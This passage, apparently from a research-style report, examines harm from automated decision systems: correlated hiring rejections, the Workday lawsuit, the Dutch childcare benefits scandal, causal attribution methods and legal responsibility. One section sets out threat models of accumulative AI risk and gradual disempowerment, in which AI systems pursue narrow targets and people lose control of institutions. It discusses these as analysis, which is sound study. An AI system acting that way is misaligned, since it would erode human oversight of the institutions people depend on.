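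Some applicants may have been rejected everywhere because they were unsuitable for every job they tried, rather than because of a shared fault. The researchers had no independent measure of ability. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants ignored by every company was close to what would be expected by chance. But the economists had designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ, so ten careful recruiters working separately would also reject some of the same people.

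People who keep getting rejected also keep applying, so they could be overrepresented among those with ten applications. In a simulation that avoids this problem, pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models at the researchers' request. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But when the researchers randomly picked positions that each person might plausibly have applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

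An investigator with access to a vendor could repeat this test with a few hundred past applicants. Limiting the test to people who later did well in similar jobs would help separate shared mistakes from shared good judgement.

Adding up results across employers can also hide harm. US regulators use a rule of thumb that a hiring process deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. Across all pymetrics positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, about 11% of the positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. Auditors therefore need to examine each position separately, as well as each person's results across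 positions.

### Language models that make the same choices

Employers can end up with similar decisions even if they buy from different suppliers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to agree even when they are wrong. It also simulated hiring markets to study what happens when companies rely on these models.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested models from ten developers. In each test, they gave a model a job advert and two invented candidates and asked it to choose one to interview. They then changed one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age, but kept the skills and work history the same. They covered 76 occupations and ran 121,600 tests on each version of each model.

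The share of candidates whom all ten models turned down rose from 5.6% with the "base" models, which had only learned to predict text, to 17.3% with the versions that their developers had trained further to follow instructions. All ten would have turned down about one candidate in 1,000 if they had chosen at random, and half of the candidates if they had made identical choices.

Much of the extra agreement may reflect better decisions, because further training made the models better at choosing candidates whose skills and experience matched the job. The 17.3% is therefore not an error rate. The differences between groups are more worrying. Total rejection ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the candidate's apparent race, gender and age, and skills can't explain that range because the researchers held them constant. Age had the largest effect. Training made the models 3.6% less likely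 to choose older candidates, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten models.

An employer who checked one of these models might find a small age bias and consider it tolerable. An older applicant could meet the same bias at every company. (The models were small enough to run on a single chip, so the figures may not apply to the most capable commercial ones.)

### The case for sharing a system

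*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the danger of exclusion is exaggerated. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and employers fill them all, ten people will be left without one whatever software the employers use. With a shared ranking, the first employer hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on. A candidate rejected by one employer won't necessarily be rejected by the rest, because the best remaining candidate changes after each hire.

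Separate algorithms can also exclude good candidates. Someone every algorithm ranks second could end up without a job if each employer's first choice is a different person.

This argument works for a fixed number of jobs, but it is much less convincing for benefits or insurance claims. If software wrongly refuses a tenant a housing supplement, the agency doesn't give that supplement to the next person on a list. Ten agencies that share a fault can therefore increase the number of people who go without. Even in hiring, it matters whether the same ten people are left out every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and experience. That is true, but applicants have to stay employed to gain some of that experience.

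They give more weight to the objection that sharing an algorithm wastes information. In a 2021 model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, two companies each choose between their own algorithm and a more accurate shared one. Each does better by choosing the shared one, whatever the other does. Yet their two hires can be worse on average than if both companies had used their own algorithms, because two independent judgements contain more information than one judgement used twice.

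Later work by Peng and Garg extends this to many employers. If each uses a separate but equally accurate algorithm, a strong candidate has many chances to score highly, and as the number of employers grows, it becomes almost certain that only the best candidates are hired. Averaging the separate algorithms into one could capture the same information, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt that companies could easily do this.

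The total loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in that model. But overall welfare can stay almost the same even when the same few people bear most of the loss.

The strongest argument for a shared system is that someone can correct it for everyone at once. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend directly on one ranking. Suppose a regulator would find a fault in a shared tool after ten weeks, but would need 100 weeks to find similar faults in ten separate tools. If the shared tool makes as many wrongful rejections a week as the ten separate tools combined, sharing cuts wrongful rejections by 90%, although the remaining ones fall on fewer people.

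That benefit depends on someone checking the system and having the power to change it. Robodebt used one formula across Australia, so a single decision could stop it everywhere, but the government took more than four years to make that decision.

### Mobley v. Workday

A US lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations, may address some of these questions for real applicants. According to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026), the plaintiff alleges that the company's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him.

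A run of 100 rejections doesn't prove that the software was at fault. An applicant with an independent 3% chance of success on each application (an invented figure) would still have about a 5% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. An investigator needs records from many applicants and employers to know whether the rejections had a common cause.

In May 2025 the court provisionally let people join an age discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 a judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The plaintiffs now want to represent much larger groups of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability.

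Workday asked the judge on 10 November 2026 to refuse that request and to break up the existing age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

The company says employers make the decisions, and there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000. Two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on. If that is right, the monoculture is weaker than one would expect from the number of customers. In the plaintiffs' written statements, only 112 of roughly 600 employers had enabled a disputed feature.

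Workday also argues that applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from those 112 employers as from the rest. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because rejection and silence are common everywhere, and people who join such a lawsuit have mostly experienced both. Comparing success rates would be more useful. For example, similar applicants might have got interviews from 5% of applications to employers without the features and 2% of applications to employers with them. Both groups of employers would have rejected or ignored nearly everyone, but the features might still have more than halved applicants' chances of an interview.

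According to Workday, the plaintiffs' data also don't include applicants' ages, and their expert gave no opinion on whether the software caused the rejections. Whatever the court decides about the supplier's liability, an investigator would want records that link each person's applications across employers, show which software features were on, and include at least an estimate of the person's age.

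### The accumulative hypothesis

Some philosophers think that harms from AI could add up across a whole society and eventually destroy it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this with the more familiar idea of a sudden catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. The accumulative hypothesis has five steps:

1. Many AI systems cause local damage, such as job losses, disinformation or intrusive surveillance.
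2. The damage spreads through connected parts of society, including markets, politics and the military.
3. Different kinds of damage make one another worse.
4. Society gradually loses its ability to recover.
5. A shock that it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. A cyberattack cuts power on three continents, and already unstable financial markets crash. People who have stopped trusting the news can't agree on what to do, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The story shows how these events could combine, but it isn't a forecast.

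Small faults in several agencies' software can together make a tribunal less resilient, even though each fault might look harmless until a shock comes. Suppose a tribunal can decide 5,000 appeals a month and normally receives 4,000. If a faulty benefits system suddenly produces 60,000 extra appeals, the tribunal can clear 1,000 of them a month and will need five years to finish. If small faults in other agencies' software had already raised the normal number to 4,500, clearing the backlog would take ten years, and at 5,000 it would never shrink.

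Vredenburgh explains in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that financial crises can develop in a similar way. Banks gradually reduced their reserves, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its problems didn't prompt stricter rules. Vredenburgh also points out that each decision to deploy an AI system may add too little risk to justify caution, even if all the decisions together add a great deal. A government that assesses systems one at a time could approve them all.

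#### Objections and replies

Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or preventing recovery. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but the world's economies and institutions survived it, so it gives little support to the idea of irreversible collapse.

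Institutions also adapt. The tribunal could hire more judges, or the government could suspend the faulty software. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, acknowledges that harms could offset one another, since a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms. But he argues that AI could weaken the ability to adapt. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, repeated emergencies could exhaust public services, and disinformation could make it harder to agree on a response. Wealthy people might be slow to act because they could protect themselves from the worst effects.

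Harms could plausibly interact in these ways. But Bales deliberately focuses on what could go wrong, so his argument can't show that the harmful interactions would outweigh the helpful ones. He claims only that the possibility deserves more study.

The hypothesis is also hard to test. If nothing collapses, a supporter can always say that society hasn't reached its limit yet. Kasirzadeh accepts that the interactions are complex, and calls for monitoring and computer simulations to look for early warning signs. Vredenburgh suggests learning from the stress tests that central banks use to estimate whether a bank could survive a sudden loss. A government could run a similar test on its appeals system by simulating faults in tax, housing and benefits software in the same month, and estimating how long people would wait for a decision.

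Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. On average, the experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations took no extra precautions. But a loss of $100 billion could count as a catastrophe, which is far short of the end of civilisation, and the experts rated each risk separately, so their ratings don't show how the risks would interact.

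### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose control of their institutions without any sudden collapse, a process they call gradual disempowerment. They reason that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs people to work, pay taxes and carry out its decisions, so it has reasons to keep them reasonably content. If AI does more of this work, those reasons weaken.

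Bales describes a similar process:

1. AI becomes better, cheaper or faster than people at more tasks.
2. Organisations that refuse to use it fall behind, so the most powerful ones hand over more of their decisions.
3. Human preferences have less influence on those decisions, and AI systems pursue narrow interests or easily measured targets such as economic output.
4. People struggle to regain control, because the powerful benefit from the arrangement and any organisation that abandons AI by itself loses to its competitors.

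If this lasts, humanity could survive but permanently lose the chance of a much better future.

One objection is that people's influence doesn't come only from their work. They can also vote, sue, protest and pass laws that require human decisions. A defender of the argument could reply that these powers also rely on people, such as the officials who carry out a court's orders. Another objection is that institutions already serve narrow interests and chase poor measures of success. Bales agrees, but thinks AI could make this worse by concentrating power and increasing the scale of mistakes. He acknowledges that AI could also make governments more capable. Nobody yet knows which effect would be stronger.

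### How far the documented cases go

Cases of automated decisions support the early steps of both arguments, but not the later ones.

| Argument | Step | Evidence from automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulative | Many systems cause local harm | Strong, though Robodebt used simple rules and not advanced AI |
| Accumulative | Harm spreads to other parts of life | Some: debt and crime rose in Indiana's automated counties, perhaps partly for other reasons |
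| Accumulative | Harms from different systems make one another worse | None at the scale of a society |
| Accumulative | Society loses its ability to recover | None: agencies removed their own checks, but courts and ombudsmen still intervened |
| Accumulative | A shock causes irreversible collapse | None |
| Disempowerment | Organisations replace human decision-makers | Strong: Robodebt, Indiana and Australian aged care |
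| Disempowerment | Institutions then serve people less well | Some, but savings targets and poor management also contributed |
| Disempowerment | People can't regain control | Evidence against: Indiana brought back local decisions and Australia ended Robodebt |

The pymetrics study of shared hiring software shows that the same people can be rejected repeatedly, but it doesn't show that this weakens a labour market or a government.

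The reversals in Indiana and Australia are encouraging, but they may give too favourable a picture. Investigators know most about the harmful systems that a court, journalist or auditor exposed. If a society were losing its ability to find and correct such systems, fewer of them would come to light.

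## Tracing harm to its causes

A government can switch off a harmful system without knowing which part of it caused the damage, as Indiana did. It needs to know which part did if it wants to repair a system that must keep running, or to compensate the right people.

An investigator has to find out whether the system raised the rate of harm, which part of it caused the increase, and whether it harmed a particular person. Each question needs its own evidence. A difference-in-differences comparison like Indiana's can show that a new system raised the rate of harm, but it can't show which part was responsible or whether a particular claimant would have lost her benefit anyway.

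### From a rate to a person

Suppose that an agency's clerks wrongly end 4% of benefits, that the figure rises to 6% after the agency brings in software, and that a fair comparison rules out other explanations. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The relative risk, or RR, is the new rate divided by the old one:

RR = 6% ÷ 4% = 1.5

The attributable fraction is the share of harm in the affected group that would not have occurred without the system:

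attributable fraction = (RR − 1) ÷ RR = 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1/3

Out of every 10,000 claimants, 600 now wrongly lose their benefit instead of 400, but no one can tell from these figures which 200 are the extra ones. Each of the 600 can show only a one-in-three chance that the software made the difference, which is well short of "more likely than not". That chance exceeds one half only when the software more than doubles the rate of wrongful terminations (a relative risk above 2). Even if software increased wrongful terminations by 90%, the chance for each claimant would still be below 50%.

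But one in three is a minimum. It is the true probability only if the software repeats every mistake the clerks would have made and then adds 200 of its own. Software and clerks tend to make different mistakes, so the software may also have spared some people whom a clerk would have cut off:

| Per 10,000 claimants | Software repeats all the clerks' mistakes | Repeats half | Repeats none |
|---|---|---|---|
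| Wrongly cut off either way | 400 | 200 | 0 |
| Wrongly cut off only by the software | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Wrongly cut off only by the clerks | 0 | 200 | 400 |
| Chance that the software caused a given wrongful termination | 33% | 67% | 100% |

The probability of causation is the chance that a person who was harmed would have escaped the harm without the system. The rates are 4% and 6% in every column, so the rates alone are consistent with any probability of causation from one third to 1. An agency that reports one third as the actual probability is assuming that its software never protected anyone.

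The fraction also leaves out the harm of being cut off earlier than a clerk would have done it. If the software cut someone off in March and a clerk would have done so in November, she is counted in both the 4% and the 6%, even though the software cost her eight months of income.

The attributable fraction can vary widely between groups of claimants. Suppose that 5% of claimants have irregular pay, and that the software wrongly cuts off 44% of them, compared with 4% under the clerks. If the rate for everyone else stays at 4%, the overall rate still rises from 4% to 6%. But the attributable fraction is 91% for claimants with irregular pay, whose relative risk is 11, and zero for everyone else. The figure of one third is an average across both groups and is wrong for both, so an investigator should calculate the fraction for the narrowest group that has enough cases.

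### When two changes interact

Agencies often automate a task and remove the staff who checked it at the same time. Suppose that an agency does both, and that an investigator can find out how many benefits it wrongly stopped under each combination. These are invented figures per 10,000 claimants:

| | With human review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Manual matching | 5 | 8 |
| Automated matching | 20 | 80 |

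Automated matching produces many false alarms, but reviewers catch most of them. Removing the reviewers does little harm under manual matching, because there are few mistakes to catch. Doing both adds 75 wrongful stops, far more than the 15 from automated matching alone plus the 3 from removing review alone. The rest is the interaction:

interaction = 80 − 20 − 8 + 5 = 57

The supplier of the matching software could truthfully say that its product added only 15 wrongful stops while reviewers were in place, and the agency could truthfully say that removing review added only 3 under the old matching. Together, these account for 18 of the 75.

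If someone has to divide up all 75, the answer depends on which change they count first:

| Order of change | Added by matching | Added by removing review |
|---|---|---|
| Matching first | 15 | 60 |
| Review removed first | 72 | 3 |
| Average | 43.5 | 31.5 |

Averaging over every possible order of the changes is called the Shapley method, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide the gains from cooperation. With two changes, it assigns each change its separate effect plus half of the interaction. This is a reasonable way to divide a compensation bill, but it is a convention. Someone who thinks an agency should answer for removing a safeguard could assign all 57 to that removal, and more data could not prove them wrong. The interaction itself is calculated from the four rates, so anyone who has them will get the same number.

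The Shapley shares are also a poor guide to what would happen if the agency reversed one of the changes. Restoring review would prevent 60 wrongful stops, nearly twice the 31.5 attributed to removing it, and going back to manual matching would prevent 72. These add up to more than 75 because reversing either change alone removes the interaction between them.

Paz (2025) makes a similar point about AI regulation in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*. Harms such as discrimination often come from a combination of models, data practices and incentives, each of which may be harmless on its own, so Paz wants regulators to look beyond the claim that "this model caused that harm". The example supports this. But Paz also wants causal analysis to be used for designing better policies and not for "retrospective blame", and better policies don't help someone who lost a benefit last year and needs to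 know why.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It stopped their payments and demanded that they repay what they had already received. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple the tax authority ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Penalties then raised their debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021.

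Two parliamentary inquiries examined the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The first reported in December 2020 on what had happened, and concluded that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part, according to DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The second examined how it could have happened, and its findings are in the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice", 2024).

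#### What went wrong

The repayment rule made small mistakes ruinous. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share could lose the benefit for the whole year. In an invented example, childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers 80% of it, and the parent can prove only €1,800 of her €2,000 share. If the agency recalculated the benefit on the €9,800 she can prove, she would owe €160. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she owes €8,000. The 2024 inquiry blamed the cabinet and parliament for laws that did not distinguish fraud from honest mistakes, and found that some of the errors in those laws had gone uncorrected for almost two decades.

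The tax authority also used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications its officials should check. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that dual nationality counted as a risk factor. The inquiry found that faults in this kind of selection made certain groups more likely to come under suspicion and violated their rights to privacy and equal treatment. It concluded that unsubstantiated risk scores and the sharing of unlawfully processed data had "exacerbated" the harm.

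Officials assumed fraud even when parents had merely sent supporting documents late, according to DutchNews (2023). The inquiry attributed this partly to financial pressures. Agencies justified fraud work with business cases that counted the benefits they expected to recover, which gave them a reason to look for fraud "even where none existed". Budget cuts had meanwhile made their service to the public worse.

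The courts could have stopped this, but for years the highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, accepted the all-or-nothing interpretation of the law. In October 2019 it ruled instead that the agency could reclaim a proportionate amount. Parliament had not changed the rule in the meantime, so the judges' earlier interpretation must have caused some of the harm. The 2024 inquiry found that the administrative courts knew how devastating the results were and failed to protect people.

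Officials also ignored warnings. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo concluding that the authority had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. The authority did not follow her advice. The inquiry found a similar failure in parliament, which passed poor laws and then didn't repair them.

Neither inquiry assigned each cause a percentage of the harm, and they were right not to. The total depended on how many parents officials checked, how many of those had faulty paperwork, and how much each had to repay. These factors multiply one another, so most of the harm resulted from their combination, as with the 57 wrongful stops in the matching example.

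#### Did an algorithm do it?

Many accounts of the scandal treat software as the main cause. Spiegeloog, an Amsterdam psychology magazine, reports that in 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm that wrongly treated dual nationality and low income as signs of fraud. It attributes the false accusations against tens of thousands of families to this algorithm.

The dates don't fit well with the model being the cause of the harm, because NL Times (2020) reports that the authority treated parents with incorrect paperwork as fraudsters from 2012, a year before the model was introduced.

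Parents could also get into trouble without a risk score. A special team investigated people suspected of helping parents to cheat, such as childminding agencies, and its cases became the basis for the compensation policy. Separately, the authority wrote to parents every year if information was missing or didn't match other records, such as the costs their childcare provider had reported. Auditdienst Rijk, the government's audit service, describes this as a standard procedure that is still in use.

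Changing one component at a time supports the same conclusion. In the invented example, if the model were removed but the all-or-nothing rule stayed, a parent whom officials picked for any other reason would still owe €8,000. With the model in place and a proportionate rule, a parent flagged unfairly would face an intrusive check and a bill for €160. She would have good grounds to complain of discrimination but would probably keep her home.

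The model therefore helps explain who had to pay the debts, because its scores directed suspicion at people with a second nationality, but it does not explain why the debts were so large. Nobody has measured how much harm the model added. Automation more broadly may have contributed more, because the yearly process produced letters in bulk, partly automatically, and a parent who did not reply could lose everything.

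Eerenberg (2026), a state secretary at the finance ministry, told parliament that about 34,000 parents had been recognized as victims of institutional bias in at least one year. The government doesn't know how many of them came through the mass letters rather than by another route, and staff would have to go through the files by hand to find out.

#### Redress in 2026

By June 2026 the government had compensated 44,000 people, after initially expecting a few thousand. It has finished nearly all the individual assessments of who was a victim, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), a progress letter to parliament. Parents whose actual losses exceeded the standard payments can claim more, but the government is far from finished handling those claims.

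About 16,000 parents are still waiting for a decision on such a claim. The Council of State (Raad van State) explains in *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026) that it could not set the agency a realistic deadline on 2 December because the agency was unable to tell it how long a claim normally takes. The court instead applied the legal limit of two weeks, which it knows the agency can't meet, and suspended penalties for lateness until June 2027.

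The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. One of the organisations handling claims completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675 to meet that deadline, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At its current pace, it would finish around the summer of 2029.

The government may also have compensated many people who weren't victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that seven sources told the newspaper NRC this was true of at least 20,000 of the 44,000. The government had decided in 2020 that stopping a benefit without first writing to the parent was a sign of bias. It believed parents who said they had received no letter, because it thought its own records were incomplete.

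A database had logged the letters the government sent in bulk, but the government assumed that no central record existed because officials kept none when they handled files by hand. Staff raised doubts about this for years, but the ministry ordered an audit only after a more specific tip in the summer of 2024. Ministerie van Financiën (2026) told parliament in February that the auditors considered the records accurate and complete.

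The estimate of 20,000 may still be too high. Eerenberg points out that the database proves only that the authority sent a standard letter, not how the parent responded, and that a parent can be a victim for several reasons. A parent who received every letter could still have lost €8,000 over a missing receipt. The ministry won't reassess all the files or ask for any money back, so the number will probably remain unknown.

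#### Proving harm to one family

Parents recognised as victims of the scandal who go to a civil court still have to prove that the state's conduct caused their losses, according to a government answer published in Officiële bekendmakingen, the official gazette.

In September 2026, an independent investigation concluded that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had caused psychological harm to two parents from Nijverdal and their children. Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026) reports that their lawyer believes this is the first time anyone has established such a link in a civil case. Examining one family can establish this link when statistics can't, because investigators can consider when the symptoms began and what else was happening at the time.

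On 25 November a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of another mother. The tax authority had reclaimed large sums from her for 2007 and every year from 2011 to 2017, and had taken some of the money out of her housing, healthcare and child benefits. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports the court's reasoning that each recovery left the family less able to cope with the next, and that the state could have foreseen that this snowball effect would cause serious hardship. The court treated the case as exceptional and has not yet decided what damage the children suffered.

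DutchNews reported in 2024 that courts had removed 3,104 children from families affected by the scandal, but some of those families would have lost custody anyway. If 2,000 removals (an invented figure) would have been expected among similar families who never received a demand, the attributable fraction would be about 36%. As in the benefits example, that would be the minimum chance that the scandal had caused any one removal.

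### How to trace the cause

#### Rebuild the timeline

The investigator should begin by listing every change that could have affected decisions, with the date it first applied to real cases. The list should include changes to software, laws, internal guidance, staffing and targets, as well as court rulings. In Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, the cancellations became unlawful on a day when the software did not change, so a list of software versions would not have shown when the problem began.

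The investigator next marks when the harm began to rise. A rise that started before a change can't be due to that change, unless people knew the change was coming and acted early. If two changes took effect on the same day, the investigator can't use the timeline to separate their effects and has to replay old cases.

#### Replay old cases with one component changed

A replay puts past cases through the system again with one part altered:

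1. Draw a random sample of old cases, with the inputs as they stood on the day of the decision.
2. Run them through the version that made the decisions, and check that it gives the same results as before.
3. Change one component, such as the matching rule, and run them again.
4. Restore that component, change another, and repeat.
5. Change both together, to measure the interaction.

The second step matters because it can show whether the rebuilt system is complete. If the system can't reproduce its past decisions, something is missing, perhaps a setting that nobody wrote down, and the later results will mean little.

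The investigator can repeat the matching by computer but needs people to repeat the review. These reviewers should get the same information and time per case as the original reviewers had, without knowing how the case ended. Giving them an hour for a file that used to get five minutes would exaggerate the harm done by removing review.

A replay can also narrow the range for the probability of causation, because it follows individual cases and not just rates. Suppose the agency in the first example puts its 600 wrongful terminations through the clerks' old procedure and finds that 250 of those benefits would have ended anyway. The software then caused the other 350, or 58%, well above the minimum of one third. The replay also shows whether each claimant would have lost her benefits under the old procedure, though this result is only as reliable as the imitation of the clerks.

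A replay's main weakness is that it holds everything else fixed. A claimant who could have phoned a caseworker might have corrected the mistake before any decision, but the replay uses the old file, which lacks that correction. Earlier decisions may also have shaped the inputs, as when police records reflect where patrols went.

#### Look for people the change did not reach

A comparison with people whose cases the software didn't handle can reveal what a replay misses. They might be claimants at offices still waiting for the software, people who applied the week before it started, or people whose cases staff still handled on paper because the software couldn't read them. If they suffered the same harm at the same rate, the software is unlikely to be the main cause. The investigator should find out why the software didn't handle their cases, since paper cases are often unusual in other ways.

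For the Dutch scandal, the most useful comparison would be between parents the model selected and parents who were investigated for other reasons. If both groups had similar paperwork faults and similar debts, the repayment rule and its enforcement would explain the size of the debts. To measure the model's contribution, an investigator would also have to estimate how many of the parents it selected would not otherwise have been checked.

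#### When records or old versions are missing

Without the old versions, an investigator may know only the first and last figures in the matching example, 5 and 80. These figures show that the changes together added 75 wrongful stops, but the investigator cannot use them to divide that total between the changes or calculate the interaction. An office that automated its matching but kept its reviewers would provide the third figure, 20. The investigator would then know that restoring review prevents 60 wrongful stops, which may be all the agency needs to know. The investigator still would not know how removing review would have affected wrongful stops under the old matching.

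Rebuilding a lost version of the software from its specification is possible but risky, because the specification describes what the designers intended. If the fault was a programming mistake, the rebuilt version won't contain it, and replaying past decisions will make the original software appear faultless.

Missing inputs are a worse problem, because the investigator then has to ask claimants for old payslips and letters. Claimants who kept them are likely to be better organised than those who didn't, and perhaps less badly harmed.

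An organisation should also have to show that a record is missing. Some Dutch parents suspect that the tax authority labelled them as deliberately or grossly at fault for their debts, a label that could block a personal repayment plan. In *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan 'Opzet/Grove Schuld'-kwalificatie* (2026), the Council of State (Raad van State) rules that the agency, Dienst Toeslagen, can't simply reply that it found no such label. If the file contains nothing about repayment plans, the agency must explain which systems it searched and how.

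Even a powerful inquiry can miss records. According to a ministerial letter on 1848.nl (2026), a site that republishes parliamentary papers, the search for the 2024 inquiry left out at least one type of file, ordinary web pages. The omission came to light in connection with a "data vault" of old tax authority files, a mix of duplicates and unique documents.

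## Deciding who is responsible and what must be proved

An investigator who knows what caused a harm still has to work out who is responsible. The Dutch inquiries found fault with ministers, officials, members of parliament and judges, and when so many people are at fault, each can blame the others. What a claimant has to prove also depends on the legal route. Under one, it may be enough to show that nobody reviewed a decision, while under another the claimant may have to show that a defective product injured them.

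### Many small contributions

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Suppose the landlord in the housing example sent the rents in a new format and the file failed to load. A developer had not written an alert for failed loads, a manager had left the alert out of the contract to save money, and a director had ended the yearly check of rents. Together they cost 4,000 tenants £1.3 million, but each could truthfully say that their part was small and usually harmless.

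Good records would show who did what, but they wouldn't make anyone's contribution larger. Thompson proposed judging officials by their own contributions, including any failure to fix the procedures they were in charge of. Their shares of the blame don't have to add up to £1.3 million. On Thompson's view the director is most to blame, despite never handling the file, because the yearly check would have caught this failure and most others.

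Some philosophers think that machine learning can leave nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that it creates a "responsibility gap". We normally blame people for what they could foresee and control, and a machine that keeps learning may do things that neither its developer nor its operator could have foreseen.

The usual argument for holding a company responsible for harm it couldn't predict is that it chose to deploy the system. A company that can't predict what its software will do knows that it can't, and it can run a pilot or keep a person in charge. This argument is persuasive when the company was reckless, but less so when it tested the system thoroughly, watched it closely and was unlucky. Even then, the company could owe people compensation without deserving blame.

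The responsibility gap is narrow for slow harm. Robodebt and Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework used rules that people had written and could read. Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse the longer a fault lasts. The Australian department could plausibly claim ignorance in April 2022, but not after it received draft legal advice in March 2024.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame can fall on the wrong person. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's main examples are accidents, including the 2009 crash of an Air France jet whose autopilot had disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a confusing situation.

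A reviewer with 20 seconds per case is in much the same position. If a wrong refusal comes to light, the file will show the reviewer's name but not that of the manager who set the pace. An investigator should therefore ask separately who could have changed the result and who could have changed the system. In Australian aged care, assessors could change neither for most home-support classifications.

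*Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (Rana, 2026) proposes a more general test for technology companies. The more a company controls how a product is designed, what data it uses and whom it does business with, the more responsible the company is. It also bears more responsibility if it could have predicted or reduced the harm, or if it alone holds evidence that affected people need. This is a standard for respecting human rights, and Rana doesn't claim that it makes a company legally liable for every harm linked to its product. Including access to evidence is a good idea because a company could otherwise make itself look less responsible by keeping the records to itself.

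### Decisions made solely by software

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to step in.

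A claimant doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong. This helps a lot when the harm is hard to trace, because it is usually easier to prove how a decision was made than how it affected someone's life.

The word "significant" can still be an obstacle when harm accumulates. A benefit payment has legal effects whatever the amount, so it probably doesn't matter that the tenant is missing only £9. A courier who loses 60p on each delivery is in a weaker position, because no single deduction is significant and a court would have to be willing to consider a year of deductions together.

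#### The SCHUFA ruling

Two organisations can also divide a decision so that neither seems to have made it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely a woman was to repay, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA would not tell her in detail how it had calculated the score, and argued that the lender had made the decision. But the lender didn't know how the score was calculated, so accepting this argument would have left her unable to get an explanation from either company.

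In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An investigator can test whether a lender does this by counting how often it approves people with low scores. If it rarely does, the score is effectively the decision. UK courts may consider the ruling but don't have to follow it.

#### The UK's version

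The UK has replaced Article 22 with rules that generally allow solely automated decisions but set tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that Article 22C has required safeguards for significant decisions of this kind since 5 February 2026. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them give their side and challenge the outcome, and have a person step in if they ask.

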